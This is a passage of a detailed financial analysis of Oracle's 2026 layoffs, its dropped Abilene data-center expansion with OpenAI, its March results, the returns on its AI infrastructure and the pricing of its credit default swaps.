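For *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success*, Millward (2026) read dozens of LinkedIn posts by people who had lost their jobs in the September round. They included engineers, support staff and managers of large customer accounts. Some worked for NetSuite, which sells accounting software, or for Cerner, Oracle's hospital records business. Others worked in cloud infrastructure, the business Oracle was borrowing to expand. One of them had coordinated repairs to keep AI chips available in Oracle's data centers, so working on AI data centers did not protect everyone. The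 posts can't show how the cuts were distributed across the company.

### Short of cash, or replaced by AI?

Bloomberg reported that Oracle was cutting jobs because it needed cash and because it expected AI to take over some of the work. Oracle has talked mainly about AI. In its results on 10 March, it said that AI coding tools let it "build more software in less time with fewer people" and that it had reorganized its product developers into smaller groups. Its annual report said that using AI across its operations had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". In September, Oracle also linked part of the enlarged restructuring plan to bringing AI into some functions, according to 金融界's *一边加码AI投入一边努力控费！甲骨文(ORCL.US)2026财年重组成本再增7亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

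These statements are good evidence that AI played some part in the cuts, but weaker evidence that it was the main cause, which is how Stan presented it. In the same passage of the annual report, Oracle also lists management changes, product changes, poor performance, new strategies and acquisitions as reasons for adjusting its workforce. Oracle also sells AI, and layoffs that seem to prove its products work are better publicity than layoffs to save money. An Oracle reseller whom Millward interviewed made a similar connection, saying that the cuts could be a sign that AI is replacing some of Oracle's own engineering work, which would make them a powerful demonstration of the technology.

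In the quarter after the March announcement, spending on sales and marketing fell by $238 million, more than four-fifths of the total saving in the four areas. Research and development spending fell by only $41 million, mostly because of lower share-based pay. If coding tools were the main reason for the job cuts, the savings should have been largest in research and development. Spending there rose 4 percent in fiscal 2026 as a whole, and Oracle spent more on both employees and computer equipment.

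This could still be consistent with Oracle's account. Its developers may be producing more software for the same money, and AI can replace some sales work too. Oracle recorded 42 percent of the plan's costs outside its three operating businesses, in the group that includes its developers and administrators, and most of that was severance. So it probably did dismiss many developers and spend the savings on other research.

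The explanation that Oracle cut jobs to save cash comes mostly from Bloomberg's sources and outside analysts. The strongest evidence for it is the hiring slowdown in the cloud division. A company with plenty of money would be unlikely to hold back hiring in its fastest-growing business, though Oracle may also have thought AI would let it manage with fewer new hires. Oracle comes fairly close to this explanation in its annual report, but doesn't mention a cash shortage. It says that most of the plan's measures supported its emphasis on cloud products, and that investments, including in cloud infrastructure, offset some of the savings.

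However, layoffs alone are poor evidence of a cash shortage. Amazon, which takes in far more cash, has cut about 57,000 corporate jobs since 2022, according to Stanciuc. Oracle's plan was already under way by the summer of 2025, before investors became worried about its borrowing.

The need for cash probably explains the size and timing of the March cuts better than AI does, though AI may have helped Oracle decide which jobs it could do without. The difference matters to Oracle's lenders because it affects whether the savings will last. Oracle can keep its costs down without harming the business if AI does the work of the people it cut. Otherwise, the remaining employees have to do more, and Oracle warns that restructuring can lower productivity, drive away skilled people and fail to deliver the expected savings.

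The job cuts could cost Oracle the most in customer support. Software support brought in $19.8 billion in fiscal 2026 and provides much of the steady income that helps Oracle pay its lenders. If worse service led customers to cancel contracts worth 5 percent of that revenue, Oracle would lose about $1 billion a year, nearly a third of the $3.2 billion the cuts might save.

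## March 2026: the Abilene expansion that Oracle and OpenAI dropped

On 6 March 2026, the day after news of Oracle's planned job cuts, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the two companies had dropped a plan to expand their data center campus in Abilene, Texas, after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. This news also raised doubts about Oracle's finances. The companies kept the existing campus and their main contract.

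### The extra 600 megawatts

O'Brien (2026) reports in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* that the campus began as a plan for a cryptocurrency mine. Crusoe now develops the buildings, Oracle rents them and fills them with Nvidia chips, and OpenAI uses the chips to train and run its models. The plan is for eight buildings, each holding about 50,000 Blackwell chips. Two were running in March 2026. They draw mainly on the Texas grid, and Oracle has described the 350-megawatt gas plant on the site as a backup.

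The expansion was always a separate project. In a September 2025 fact sheet, Oracle called it a "potential additional expansion of 600 megawatts" near the flagship site, and Fortune (2025) placed it at another site in Abilene. But in March 2026, journalists described a plan to expand the campus from 1.2 gigawatts to about 2.0, which is more than the 1.8 gigawatts that an additional 600 megawatts would give.

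The two figures probably measure power differently. A data center's IT power is the electricity that reaches its computers, while its total power also includes other uses, such as cooling and lighting. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the Stargate sites by a research group that tracks AI computing, warns that companies have not consistently used either measure when reporting capacity. The eight Abilene buildings have 824 megawatts of IT power, or 103 each, and about 1.2 gigawatts of total power.

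Oracle had pushed OpenAI to take six more buildings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas*. Six buildings like the existing ones would have 618 megawatts of IT power, close to the 600 in the fact sheet. Their total power draw would be about 900 megawatts, which would bring the site to 2.1 gigawatts. So "600 megawatts" and "2 gigawatts" most likely describe the same plan.

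On that reading, the expansion would have made the campus three-quarters larger and added about 300,000 chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts the cost of each existing building at $3.9 billion, so six more would have cost about $23 billion. If equipment makes up 65 percent of that, as Oracle estimates for large projects, the chips and other hardware would have cost around $15 billion. That is as much as the increase in planned spending that alarmed Oracle's shareholders in December. The developer would also have needed a new construction loan; the loan for the last six buildings at Abilene was $7.1 billion.

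### What Oracle denied

Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had been discussing the expansion since mid-2025 and had reached preliminary agreements to rent the space, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*, which retells Bloomberg's story. After the talks failed, Crusoe looked for another tenant. Nvidia wanted its own chips in the new buildings rather than those of its rival AMD, so it paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped bring in Meta.

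Oracle's shares closed 1.1 percent lower that day, while shares in Applied Digital, which develops data centers, fell more than 10 percent. *Oracle, OpenAI Scrap Texas AI Data Center Expansion Plans; Meta Eyes Site* (Suresh, 2026) links Applied Digital's drop to the same news. Investors seem to have been more worried about developers losing tenants than about Oracle losing this site.

Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, quickly confirmed on X that the company had considered expanding Abilene further but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026) dates his post to 6 March. An unnamed source told Reuters that the 600 megawatts would come from another campus already being built, and that the companies' agreement for 4.5 gigawatts, the capacity in OpenAI's $300 billion contract,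 remained on track. Babu and Singh reported both statements in *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports*.

On Monday, 9 March, Oracle posted on X that recent media reports about Abilene were "false and incorrect". It said that it and Crusoe were "operating in lockstep", that two buildings were fully operational and the rest on track, and that it had completed its leases for the additional 4.5 gigawatts. None of this was about the expansion. Bloomberg reporter Ed Ludlow replied that the companies "are not moving ahead with the planned expansion lease" and that the 4.5-gigawatt agreement stood. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) calls his reply a correction, but Bloomberg had reported from the start that the larger agreement was on track, as Suresh's summary from 6 March shows.

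Oracle posted again on Tuesday, the day its quarterly results were due. It said that Abilene "remains on schedule, with 200MW already operational", and that any claim of a delay to the planned capacity was inaccurate, according to Stocktwits' *Oracle Says Flagship Data Center Expansion On Track*. The headline is wrong, because Oracle was defending the eight buildings, not the expansion.

| Claim | Oracle's public response | Other evidence |
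|---|---|---|
| Oracle and OpenAI dropped the expansion | Did not address it | Katti confirmed that OpenAI had put the capacity elsewhere |
| Financing held up the talks | Did not address it | Katti gave no reason for OpenAI's choice |
| Oracle and Crusoe were on bad terms | Denied it | Crusoe also said relations were good |
| The existing eight buildings were late | Denied it | The completion date had moved from mid-2026 to the end of 2026 |
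| The 4.5-gigawatt agreement was in trouble | Denied it | Bloomberg and Reuters had both reported that it stood |

Oracle's denial is weakest on the schedule. In its September fact sheet, Oracle expected all eight buildings to be complete in mid-2026. On 27 March, less than three weeks after Oracle's post, Crusoe (2026) expected completion at the end of 2026. Oracle may have been using a newer schedule when it said the site was on time, but the expected completion date had slipped by about six months since September.

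Oracle's claim about the 4.5 gigawatts is easier to accept. That capacity is spread over several campuses in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan. Some accounts, including Argus Media's, place all of it at Abilene, which makes the lost expansion look like part of a collapsing project. Oracle's fact sheet suggests that the 600-megawatt expansion counted toward the 4.5 gigawatts, because it gives a total of "over 5.5 gigawatts" for the new sites, Abilene and the expansion, and 4.5 plus Abilene's 1.2 is 5.7. If so, Oracle had promised OpenAI the capacity but could put it somewhere else.

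### Newer chips and a cold winter

The technology publication The Information gave a fuller account on 9 March. It reported that OpenAI had turned down the expansion several weeks earlier. Oracle still planned to go ahead for a different AI customer, according to someone involved in the talks, but dropped that plan too the weekend before the article appeared. The Information also reported that demand for AI computing was not cooling.

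The "real reason" for OpenAI's decision, on this account, was that the expansion site would have no power for about another year. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* explains that new buildings full of Blackwell chips would have been out of date by the time they opened, because Nvidia planned to start shipping Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, in the second half of 2026. By the article's figures, Rubin cuts the cost of producing each token, a short piece of text, to about a tenth of Blackwell's and needs a quarter as many chips to train some kinds of model.

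Oracle buys its chips when a building is nearly ready, so it could have bought Rubin chips for Abilene. This explanation therefore works only if buildings designed for Blackwell don't suit Rubin, or if OpenAI could get Rubin chips running sooner at another site.

Some evidence supports both. Newer chips put more computing power, and so more heat, into each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. Crusoe later designed a campus for the neighboring site with two buildings that have 336 megawatts of IT power each, more than three times as much as the existing ones. Crusoe says the new buildings can support the rack densities that the next generation of chips requires. The Decoder also reported that OpenAI planned to put Rubin chips in a different data center. In September 2026, Magouyrk named the campus in neighboring Shackelford County as Oracle's next gigawatt-scale site and said that customers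 would get their first Rubin systems by the end of November.

If the chip explanation is right, OpenAI wanted as much computing as before but with better chips, which is a good sign for demand. It is less reassuring for anyone lending against Oracle's rent. Oracle's leases last much longer than a generation of chips, and a customer that turns down new buildings to get better chips might also leave old ones for the same reason when its contract ends.

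So far, older chips have held their value. According to Constellation Research, Magouyrk told analysts in September that customers had renewed or bought up expiring chip capacity at prices 20 percent above the previous contracts, and that most of those chips were at least four years old. But Oracle says demand is growing faster than supply, so these prices can't show what the chips would fetch in a glut.

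The other technical explanation was winter weather, which damaged or disrupted some of the liquid-cooling equipment at Abilene early in 2026 and put several buildings out of action for days, according to Bloomberg's sources. The chips there produce too much heat for air alone to cool them, so pipes carry liquid past them in a closed loop. If the liquid stops flowing, the operator has to shut the machines down.

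"Several buildings" is odd because only two were in service at the time, though the sources may have been counting buildings where Oracle was still installing equipment. Such an outage is unrelated to how much computing OpenAI wants. Frequent outages could matter to lenders, but this is a weak explanation for the lost expansion. Suresh's summary of the Bloomberg story describes the outage as a source of friction between Oracle and Crusoe, not a reason the talks failed. The next tenant also chose Crusoe and closed-loop liquid cooling.

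### Microsoft takes the site

That tenant was Microsoft. By 11 March it was in advanced talks to rent hundreds of megawatts there, while Meta was still talking to Crusoe, according to The Information. On 24 March, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had agreed to rent the site, with roughly 700 megawatts of capacity. Crusoe announced the project three days later.

The two Microsoft buildings will have 672 megawatts of IT power and their own 900-megawatt power plant. Crusoe expected to switch on the first building in mid-2027, which supports the claim that power was at least a year away. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) found the site under construction in July and projected that it would reach full IT power in the last quarter of 2027 and cost $25.5 billion. With Microsoft's buildings, the whole Abilene site should reach 2.1 gigawatts, about what Oracle and OpenAI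 had once planned.

Microsoft agreed to rent the site 18 days after Bloomberg's first story. The agreement is the best evidence that demand for computing had not disappeared, better than any of the companies' statements, because Microsoft was committing money. It doesn't show that OpenAI's own demand was secure. Microsoft once supplied all of OpenAI's cloud computing and still owned about 27 percent of the company, but O'Brien describes the two as increasingly developing AI separately.

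Microsoft's arrival also kept Crusoe's site from sitting empty. The Texas grid could similarly have been left with unused equipment. Argus Media reported that the expansion alone would have required new substations and large transformers, or a large power plant on the site. Joshua Rhodes, a researcher at the University of Texas, asked who would pay for such equipment when a developer cancels.

Meanwhile, Oracle's part of the campus has kept growing:

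| Date | Buildings in service | IT power | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late September 2025 | 1 | 103 megawatts | Epoch AI's estimate, from company statements and satellite images |
| Late December 2025 | 2 | 206 megawatts | Epoch AI's estimate; Oracle confirmed two buildings in March |
| Late May 2026 | 4 | 412 megawatts | Epoch AI's estimate |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 megawatts | Magouyrk's statement to analysts |
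| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 megawatts | Epoch AI's estimate |

The last line is little more than a projection, because Epoch AI assumed that the final building would take as long to finish as an earlier one had, and its latest satellite image dates from July. Its April count of four operational buildings was too high. It now dates the third and fourth to late May, because Oracle said on 22 April that 200 megawatts were running, about as much as two buildings use. The safest count for early December is therefore six buildings, with the last two possibly in service.

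Oracle's delivery figures support the count of six buildings. Magouyrk said Oracle had delivered 131,000 chips at Abilene in the quarter to August, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before. That implies about 69,000 in the earlier quarter and about 200,000 over the six months, enough to fill four buildings in addition to the two Oracle had already filled. He also said OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model there, so the campus was being used as intended, though it was finished later than Oracle had first said.

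### Whose financing?

The remaining explanation, financing, matters most to Oracle's lenders. Tom's Hardware summarizes Bloomberg's account as "difficult financing terms". That could mean that banks wanted too much interest on a construction loan that depended on Oracle's rent, that Oracle was unwilling to find another $15 billion for equipment, or that Oracle and OpenAI disagreed about which of them should pay for the chips in advance.

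Either of the first two would be a sign of strain on Oracle's credit. The third could simply be hard bargaining, since by then Oracle was asking more of its customers to pay for their own capacity. The companies' public statements don't establish which it was.

The first explanation is plausible because the banks had trouble selling their loans for the Vantage campuses a month earlier, although Oracle's bond sale in February succeeded. Microsoft had a better credit rating and far more cash, so its success with the site doesn't show that Oracle could have financed it on similar terms.

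OpenAI's refusal alone doesn't explain why Oracle dropped the expansion, because Oracle wanted to go ahead with another AI customer and then changed its mind. Microsoft, meanwhile, was willing to accept roughly the same wait for power. This suggests some limit on Oracle's side, and money is the obvious candidate, but that is only a guess. The other customer may have backed out, or may have needed its computing sooner than Microsoft did.

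Dropping the expansion did not necessarily save Oracle much. If Oracle supplies the same 600 megawatts to OpenAI from another campus, it still has to rent a building and equip it with chips. It saved money mainly by not also building for the second customer, but it gave up that customer's revenue.

Oracle could drop the expansion because it had not signed the lease. But that week it said it had already signed leases for the full 4.5 gigawatts, so it will still owe rent on those sites if OpenAI's needs change again.

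## March 2026: third-quarter results and what analysts asked about returns

On 10 March, four days after the news about Abilene, Oracle (2026) reported its results for December to February. Revenue was $17.2 billion, up 22 percent from a year earlier. Rented infrastructure brought in $4.9 billion of that, up 84 percent, and the backlog reached $553 billion. Oracle also raised its revenue forecast for fiscal 2027 to $90 billion, a third more than the $67 billion it expected for fiscal 2026.

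The shares rose nearly 10 percent in after-hours trading (Gerut, 2026, *Oracle blows investors away with 22% ‘hyper growth’*). They had lost about 20 percent since the start of the year. Adjusted earnings of $1.79 a share beat analysts' forecast of about $1.71, but infrastructure revenue only matched their forecasts. The new revenue forecast, and Oracle's statement that it would not have to raise money for most of its newest contracts, probably mattered to investors as much as the quarter's results did.

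Oracle called this its first quarter in more than 15 years in which revenue and adjusted earnings per share both grew by at least 20 percent. A weak dollar helped, as revenue grew 18 percent at constant exchange rates. Infrastructure revenue grew 81 percent on the same basis. In October 2025, Magouyrk had shown investors a plan in which infrastructure revenue rises from $18 billion in fiscal 2026 to $34 billion in fiscal 2027 (89 percent growth) and $77 billion in fiscal 2028 (126 percent growth), so the March figure kept Oracle roughly on course but not ahead. Oracle (2026) reported in September that infrastructure growth had risen to 121 percent in the quarter to August 2026.

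The cash figures were much worse. Oracle publishes them as running totals for the previous twelve months:

| Twelve months to | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $20.8 billion | $21.2 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| August 2025 | $21.5 billion | $27.4 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| November 2025 | $22.3 billion | $35.5 billion | −$13.2 billion |
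| February 2026 | $23.5 billion | $48.3 billion | −$24.7 billion |

In the first nine months of fiscal 2026, cash from operations grew by 13 percent while capital expenditure more than doubled. Oracle had already spent $39.2 billion but kept its capital expenditure forecast for the full year at $50 billion, which left $10.8 billion for the last quarter. It ended up spending about $16.5 billion that quarter.

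### Two questions about money

Six analysts asked questions on the call, two of them about money. John DiFucci asked about capital expenditure in fiscal 2027, and Kehring told him Oracle would discuss it at the end of the fiscal year. Oracle had forecast $23 billion in extra revenue but did not say how much it would spend to earn it.

Kehring suggested thinking about "the uncoupling of CapEx with capital requirements from Oracle". He meant that Oracle's capital expenditure would no longer show how much money it had to raise, because customers would pay for some of the equipment. The point is reasonable, but it made DiFucci's question more important, because investors now needed to know both total spending for the next year and the customers' share of it.

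Mark Moerdler asked whether the data centers create value, given what they cost to build and the cost of capital, which is the return that lenders and shareholders require. Magouyrk replied that Oracle earns a gross margin of 30 to 40 percent on AI chips, and that the capacity it delivered in the quarter earned 32 percent. He added that 10 to 20 percent of the spending goes to other services with better margins. He said Oracle's overall profitability looked lower for the moment because it was also bearing the cost of unfinished sites.

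Gross margin doesn't measure the return on Oracle's investment. It is calculated before interest is deducted, so a company that borrows at 3 percent can report the same gross margin as one that borrows at 15 percent. It also leaves out how much money Oracle has to invest and how long it waits to get that money back.

Before the results, Melissa Otto of the research firm S&P Global Visible Alpha had told Gerut that investors wanted evidence that capital expenditure was leading to higher returns on invested capital, wider margins and revenue growth. She described Oracle's debt, at three to four times shareholders' equity, as "pretty significant leverage". The ratio was 3.4 at the end of February, down from 4.4 in May 2025, because Oracle had increased its equity by retaining profits and selling the preferred stock. In March Oracle reported strong revenue growth but gave no figure for its return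 on capital.

No analyst asked about Oracle's dependence on OpenAI, although OpenAI's $300 billion contract equaled more than half of the backlog. Neither of the questions about money dealt with Oracle's lease commitments. Oracle said in its press release that "some of the largest consumers of AI Cloud capacity" had become much stronger financially, but it didn't name them.

Analysts would have had trouble checking the returns themselves. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out in *Oracle, Adding It Up* that Oracle's filings give the size of its largest contract without naming the customer, and report one blended margin for very different businesses. The accounting rules allow both. Oracle (2026) also states in its annual report that it does not track assets by business, so outsiders can't calculate the return on the money invested in AI data centers.

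### How good is the 32 percent?

Oracle had been defending its margin since the previous autumn, when The Information reported that it earned only a mid-teens percentage on renting out AI chips. In October, Oracle gave investors a range of 30 to 40 percent, which TipRanks described as a response to concerns about that report. The range was a pleasant surprise because an analyst at the investment bank Mizuho had expected 25 percent, according to Sun (2025). TipRanks reported that the shares were up 5 percent that afternoon.

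Magouyrk told analysts on that occasion that his example, a $60 billion contract with a 35 percent margin, was "illustrative of even the very largest customers". The remark mattered because a customer as large as OpenAI might be expected to negotiate a lower price. Fortune (2025) reported it a day later, when Oracle's shares fell by as much as 8.2 percent amid doubts that the company could get enough land, buildings, energy and chips to meet demand. The 32 percent margin that Oracle reported in March is near the bottom of the company's range and three points below Magouyrk's example.

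According to Oracle's accounts, revenue from cloud services and software together rose by $2.9 billion between the quarter to February 2025 and the quarter to February 2026, while the direct cost of providing them rose by $1.9 billion. The extra business therefore had a gross margin of about 35 percent. This is a rough check, but it looks like good support for what Magouyrk said.

But some of that extra revenue came from office programs and software licenses, which cost little to supply. Infrastructure revenue rose by $2.2 billion. If all the extra cost belonged to infrastructure, the margin on its added revenue was only 15 percent, about what The Information had reported. The real figure is probably between the two, since the other businesses must have incurred some of the extra cost.

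A figure near 15 percent and Magouyrk's 32 percent could both be right. His figure covers AI capacity that Oracle had delivered during the quarter, while the accounts also include the cost of sites that had not yet started earning, which is the drag he described to Moerdler. Which figure is more useful depends on how long that drag lasts.

The drag will probably last for years. Oracle delivered more than 400 megawatts of capacity in the quarter, 90 percent of it on time or early, according to a version of Magouyrk's remarks on its blog (Oracle, 2026). It had secured more than 10 gigawatts to come online over the next three years, an average of more than 800 megawatts a quarter. Oracle would then be opening sites at about twice the current pace, with more sites still unfinished. It can shorten the drag on each site, and said it had cut the time between delivering a rack of servers and earning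 revenue from it by 60 percent in several months. But the total drag will shrink only when the expansion slows or finished sites greatly outnumber unfinished ones.

The higher-margin services raise the overall margin less than they seem to. Suppose they make up 15 percent of an AI customer's spending and earn a 50 percent margin, the middle of the range Oracle gives for its cloud-based technology customers. Adding them to chips that earn 32 percent raises the overall margin to just under 35 percent. If the 32 percent already includes these services, the chips alone earn about 29 percent.

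### From a margin to a return

A simple example shows what a 32 percent gross margin means for whoever puts up the money. Oracle buys chips for $10 billion and rents them to one customer for $4 billion a year for five years. It depreciates the chips evenly over the five years, at $2 billion a year. Rent, power, staff and other direct costs come to $0.72 billion a year. That leaves a gross profit of $1.28 billion a year, or 32 percent of revenue.

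In cash, Oracle pays the $10 billion at the start, then receives $4 billion a year and pays out $0.72 billion, which leaves $3.28 billion a year. The yearly return is the rate *r* at which those five payments are worth exactly the $10 billion outlay:

10 = 3.28/(1+*r*) + 3.28/(1+*r*)² + 3.28/(1+*r*)³ + 3.28/(1+*r*)⁴ + 3.28/(1+*r*)⁵

The project's annual return is about 19 percent. At that interest rate, Oracle could borrow the whole $10 billion, use all the project's cash each year to repay the loan, and finish paying it off just as the contract ended.

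The example assumes that Oracle pays for the chips a year before it receives the first $3.28 billion, that the customer always pays in full, and that the chips are worthless after five years. It ignores overheads, interest and tax. In Oracle's own $60 billion example, a year's revenue is also about 40 percent of the cost of the equipment, and the same method gives a return of about 20 percent.

Small changes in timing make a large difference:

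| What happens | Total cash after running costs | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | $16.4 billion | 19% |
| The chips sit idle for a year, then earn for five | $16.4 billion | 14% |
| The same, but Oracle also pays the running costs in the idle year | $15.7 billion | 12% |
| The chips sit idle for a year and the contract still ends on the original date | $13.1 billion | 8% |
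| The customer stops paying after four years | $13.1 billion | 12% |
| The customer stops paying after three years | $9.8 billion | Below zero |

In the second row, the delay adds no expense but still cuts the return by more than a quarter. Because Oracle buys its chips late and pays no rent before the handover, a building handed over late does less harm than one Oracle has already filled with chips but can't switch on.

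Oracle's borrowing cost is well below 19 percent. Its debt rose from $108.1 billion at the end of November to $134.6 billion at the end of February, and interest expense for the quarter was $1.18 billion, so it was paying about 4 percent a year on its average debt. That average includes older bonds issued when interest rates were lower. The 5.7 percent rate on February's ten-year bonds is a fairer comparison for new projects, and the preferred stock costs 6.5 percent.

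Even these rates understate what it would cost to finance the project on its own. Lenders accept 5.7 percent because Oracle's software business backs the bonds. They would want a higher rate from a company that owned only the chips and one contract, and shareholders want an even higher return.

Overheads of 5 percent of revenue and a 20 percent tax on the remaining profit would also reduce the return, from 19 percent to about 13 percent. Oracle spends far more than 5 percent of its total revenue on sales and product development, but a few huge contracts need less selling than thousands of small ones. The same deductions would reduce the 8 percent return in the table to about 5 percent, slightly below the interest rate on the new bonds.

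The margin matters less than one might expect from the argument over it. With the 25 percent gross margin that Mizuho's analyst expected, the return in the example would be 15 percent. With a 15 percent margin, the return would be about 9 percent, which is a poor reward for the risk, and overheads and tax would reduce it further. But it is still more than the interest on Oracle's bonds.

The return depends more on how long the chips earn money. If Oracle wrote off the chips over its usual six years and still reported a 32 percent margin, depreciation would be $1.67 billion a year and other direct costs $1.05 billion. The chips would return 19 percent if they brought in $4 billion a year for all six years, but only about 14.5 percent if they stopped after five. Oracle would report the same margin in both cases until the chips stopped earning. Since its contracts generally run for no more than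 five years, its margins depend partly on renewals that haven't happened yet.

In June 2026, Oracle's new finance chief, Hilary Maxson, gave investors a figure closer to what Moerdler had asked for. According to Converge Digest, she expected infrastructure projects to earn a return on invested capital in the high-20-percent range once they were running steadily. This could be consistent with the 19 percent in the example, where the chips have an average book value of $5 billion over their life and the gross profit of $1.28 billion is about 26 percent of that. Returns measured this way look higher because the chips' book value falls each year while the profit stays the same.

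Maxson also addressed the risk that equipment costs rise after Oracle has agreed on a price with a customer. She said the rising cost of memory and storage had little effect on margins because Oracle fixes its prices only when it has locked in its costs. If so, the main threats to the return are delays and customers who leave.

If the customer in the example leaves after three years, Oracle has recovered $9.84 billion of its $10 billion. With interest at 5.7 percent, it still owes about $1.4 billion, but it owns chips with two years of life left, valued at $4 billion on its books. Oracle gets its money back if it can rent out the chips again or sell them for more than $1.4 billion. That seems quite likely when chips are scarce, and much less likely if a large customer has just left because AI companies are spending less.

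Oracle (2026) reported that contracts for 35,000 chips came up for renewal in the quarter to May 2026. About half of the 59 customers renewed, but they were the larger ones and kept 92 percent of the chips. Oracle sold most of the rest to other customers in the same quarter, and 97.5 percent of all its AI chips were in use. These results are encouraging, but Oracle had to find new customers for only about 2,800 chips. A single building at Abilene holds about 50,000, and OpenAI uses the whole campus.

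A reasonable answer to Moerdler is that the data centers create value if they open roughly on time and the customer pays until the end of the contract. This makes it odd that nobody asked about OpenAI. The project would pay for itself at a margin of either 25 or 35 percent, but not if the largest customer stopped paying in the third year and nobody took over the chips.

### When customers pay for the chips

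Since the December call, Oracle had signed more than $29 billion of contracts for customer-funded capacity. Magouyrk said these contracts let Oracle expand without any negative cash flow.

The $29 billion was the value of the contracts, not of the chips that customers would supply, and it equaled about 5 percent of the backlog. Most of the backlog, including the OpenAI contract from the previous summer, predated these terms. In March, therefore, customer funding could limit Oracle's additional borrowing for new contracts but did little to reduce what it needed for contracts it had already signed. By June the total had grown to $75 billion, and in September Oracle told analysts that the vast majority of its new contracts used this or a similar arrangement.

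If a customer pays in advance for chips, Oracle still counts them as capital expenditure but buys them with the customer's money. If the customer brings its own chips, they don't count as Oracle's capital expenditure, and Oracle earns less revenue because it charges only for housing and running them.

The next table applies both arrangements to the $10 billion example. It assumes that Oracle credits an advance payment evenly against the customer's bills over five years, and that it charges enough for running the customer's own chips to earn the same 32 percent margin. The margin assumption fits Oracle's statement in June that customer-funded contracts had "no degradation in margin". Of the $0.72 billion in yearly running costs, $0.5 billion is rent on a fifteen-year lease.

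| Billions of dollars | Oracle buys the chips | Customer pays in advance | Customer brings the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's own money at the start | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Revenue a year | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.06 |
| Gross profit a year | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.34 |
| Oracle's cash position if the customer leaves after three years | −0.16 | 3.84, or −0.16 if Oracle refunds the unused $4 billion | 1.02 |
| Rent Oracle still owes on the lease | 6 | 6 | 6 |

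An advance payment looks best for Oracle, because Oracle keeps the whole profit and borrows nothing. But the customer is in effect lending Oracle $10 billion without interest, and would normally want a lower price in return. If Oracle really gave up no margin, customers must have wanted the capacity badly enough to pay early.

But a customer who has paid for chips that can't be installed because the data center is late has a strong case for compensation. How much Oracle would have to refund depends on the contract.

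When the customer brings its own chips, it takes the risk that they become outdated or lose value, and Oracle gives up almost three-quarters of the profit in exchange. Oracle's percentage return looks excellent because it invests almost no money. But shareholders who bought the stock for the profits in Magouyrk's $60 billion example would need Oracle to sign nearly four such contracts to earn as much as it would from one ordinary contract of the same size.

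In both cases, the customer, rather than Oracle's lenders, pays for the chips. When the customer is Meta, which has large profits, this makes Oracle safer at little risk to anyone else. A customer that is losing money has to raise the cash from its own investors or lenders. Oracle's lenders are still better off, because a customer that has already paid for the chips loses its own money by walking away. But if that customer runs out of money, Oracle loses that customer's future payments, as it would under an ordinary contract.

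Neither arrangement reduces the amount in the last row of the table. If the customer leaves after three years, Oracle owes $6 billion in rent over the next twelve, far more than the $0.16 billion it would be short on the chips. Even if the customer stays for all five years, Oracle has to find someone else to use the building for another ten. It may well succeed, and a building with a power supply should stay useful for longer than the chips, which wear out in about six years. Although the customer has paid for the chips, Oracle remains responsible for the building for all fifteen years.

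Magouyrk said that more than 90 percent of Oracle's 10 gigawatts of capacity was fully funded and that the rest would be by the end of March. He was talking about the buildings and power plants, which Oracle's partners pay for, and he added that everything inside the data centers also needs funding. Most of that equipment was still unfunded. At about $25 billion per gigawatt, the cost in his October example, equipment for 10 gigawatts would come to about $250 billion, or less if the 10 gigawatts include power for cooling.

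Oracle's commitments to lease buildings grew much faster than its backlog between August 2025 and February 2026. Calcbench's *Oracle* (2026), an analysis by a company that compiles data from financial filings, puts the leases not yet on the balance sheet at about $260 billion at the end of February, up from roughly $100 billion in August. The backlog rose by $98 billion over the same period, to $553 billion. Part of the difference is timing, because Oracle signed the OpenAI contract first and then had to find buildings for it.

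## March 2026: the price of insurance against an Oracle default

Oracle's March results pleased its shareholders but reassured its lenders only briefly. On 27 March, seventeen days after the results, the price of insuring Oracle's debt against default closed at 198 basis points (1.98%) a year. At that price, insuring $10 million of debt cost $198,000 a year, up from about $36,000 in June 2025.

### How a credit default swap works

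The insurance is a contract called a credit default swap (CDS), usually between two banks or investment funds. The buyer pays a yearly premium, called the spread, for a fixed term, most often five years. If Oracle defaults during that time, the seller makes up the loss on the insured debt and the premiums stop. For example, if Oracle's bonds were worth 40 cents on the dollar after a default, someone who had insured $10 million of them would receive $6 million. If Oracle doesn't default, the seller keeps the premiums and pays nothing. Oracle isn't a party to the contract.

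The standard contract for a company like Oracle fixes the premium at 1 percent a year, and the buyer pays the rest of the price upfront. Traders still quote the whole price as a yearly rate.

The buyer of a credit default swap doesn't have to own the debt it insures. Swaps on single borrowers cover about $9 trillion of debt, compared with more than $150 trillion of bonds outstanding worldwide, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026).

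Under the usual contract for an American company, a default means bankruptcy or a failure to repay borrowed money after any grace period has run out. A committee of banks and investors rules on whether this has happened, and an auction of the company's bonds then determines how much the sellers owe. A downgrade to junk doesn't trigger a payout. Neither does a missed rent payment, because rent is not borrowed money. Oracle has promised landlords hundreds of billions of dollars, and it could miss those payments without triggering its swaps, although a company that can't pay its rent may soon go bankrupt, which would trigger them.

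### From a price to a probability

A seller who insures $10 million at 198 basis points collects $198,000 a year. Traders usually assume that bondholders recover 40 percent after a default, so the seller stands to lose $6 million. The premiums cover the losses, on average, if the chance of default in any one year is $198,000 divided by $6 million, or 3.3 percent. In general:

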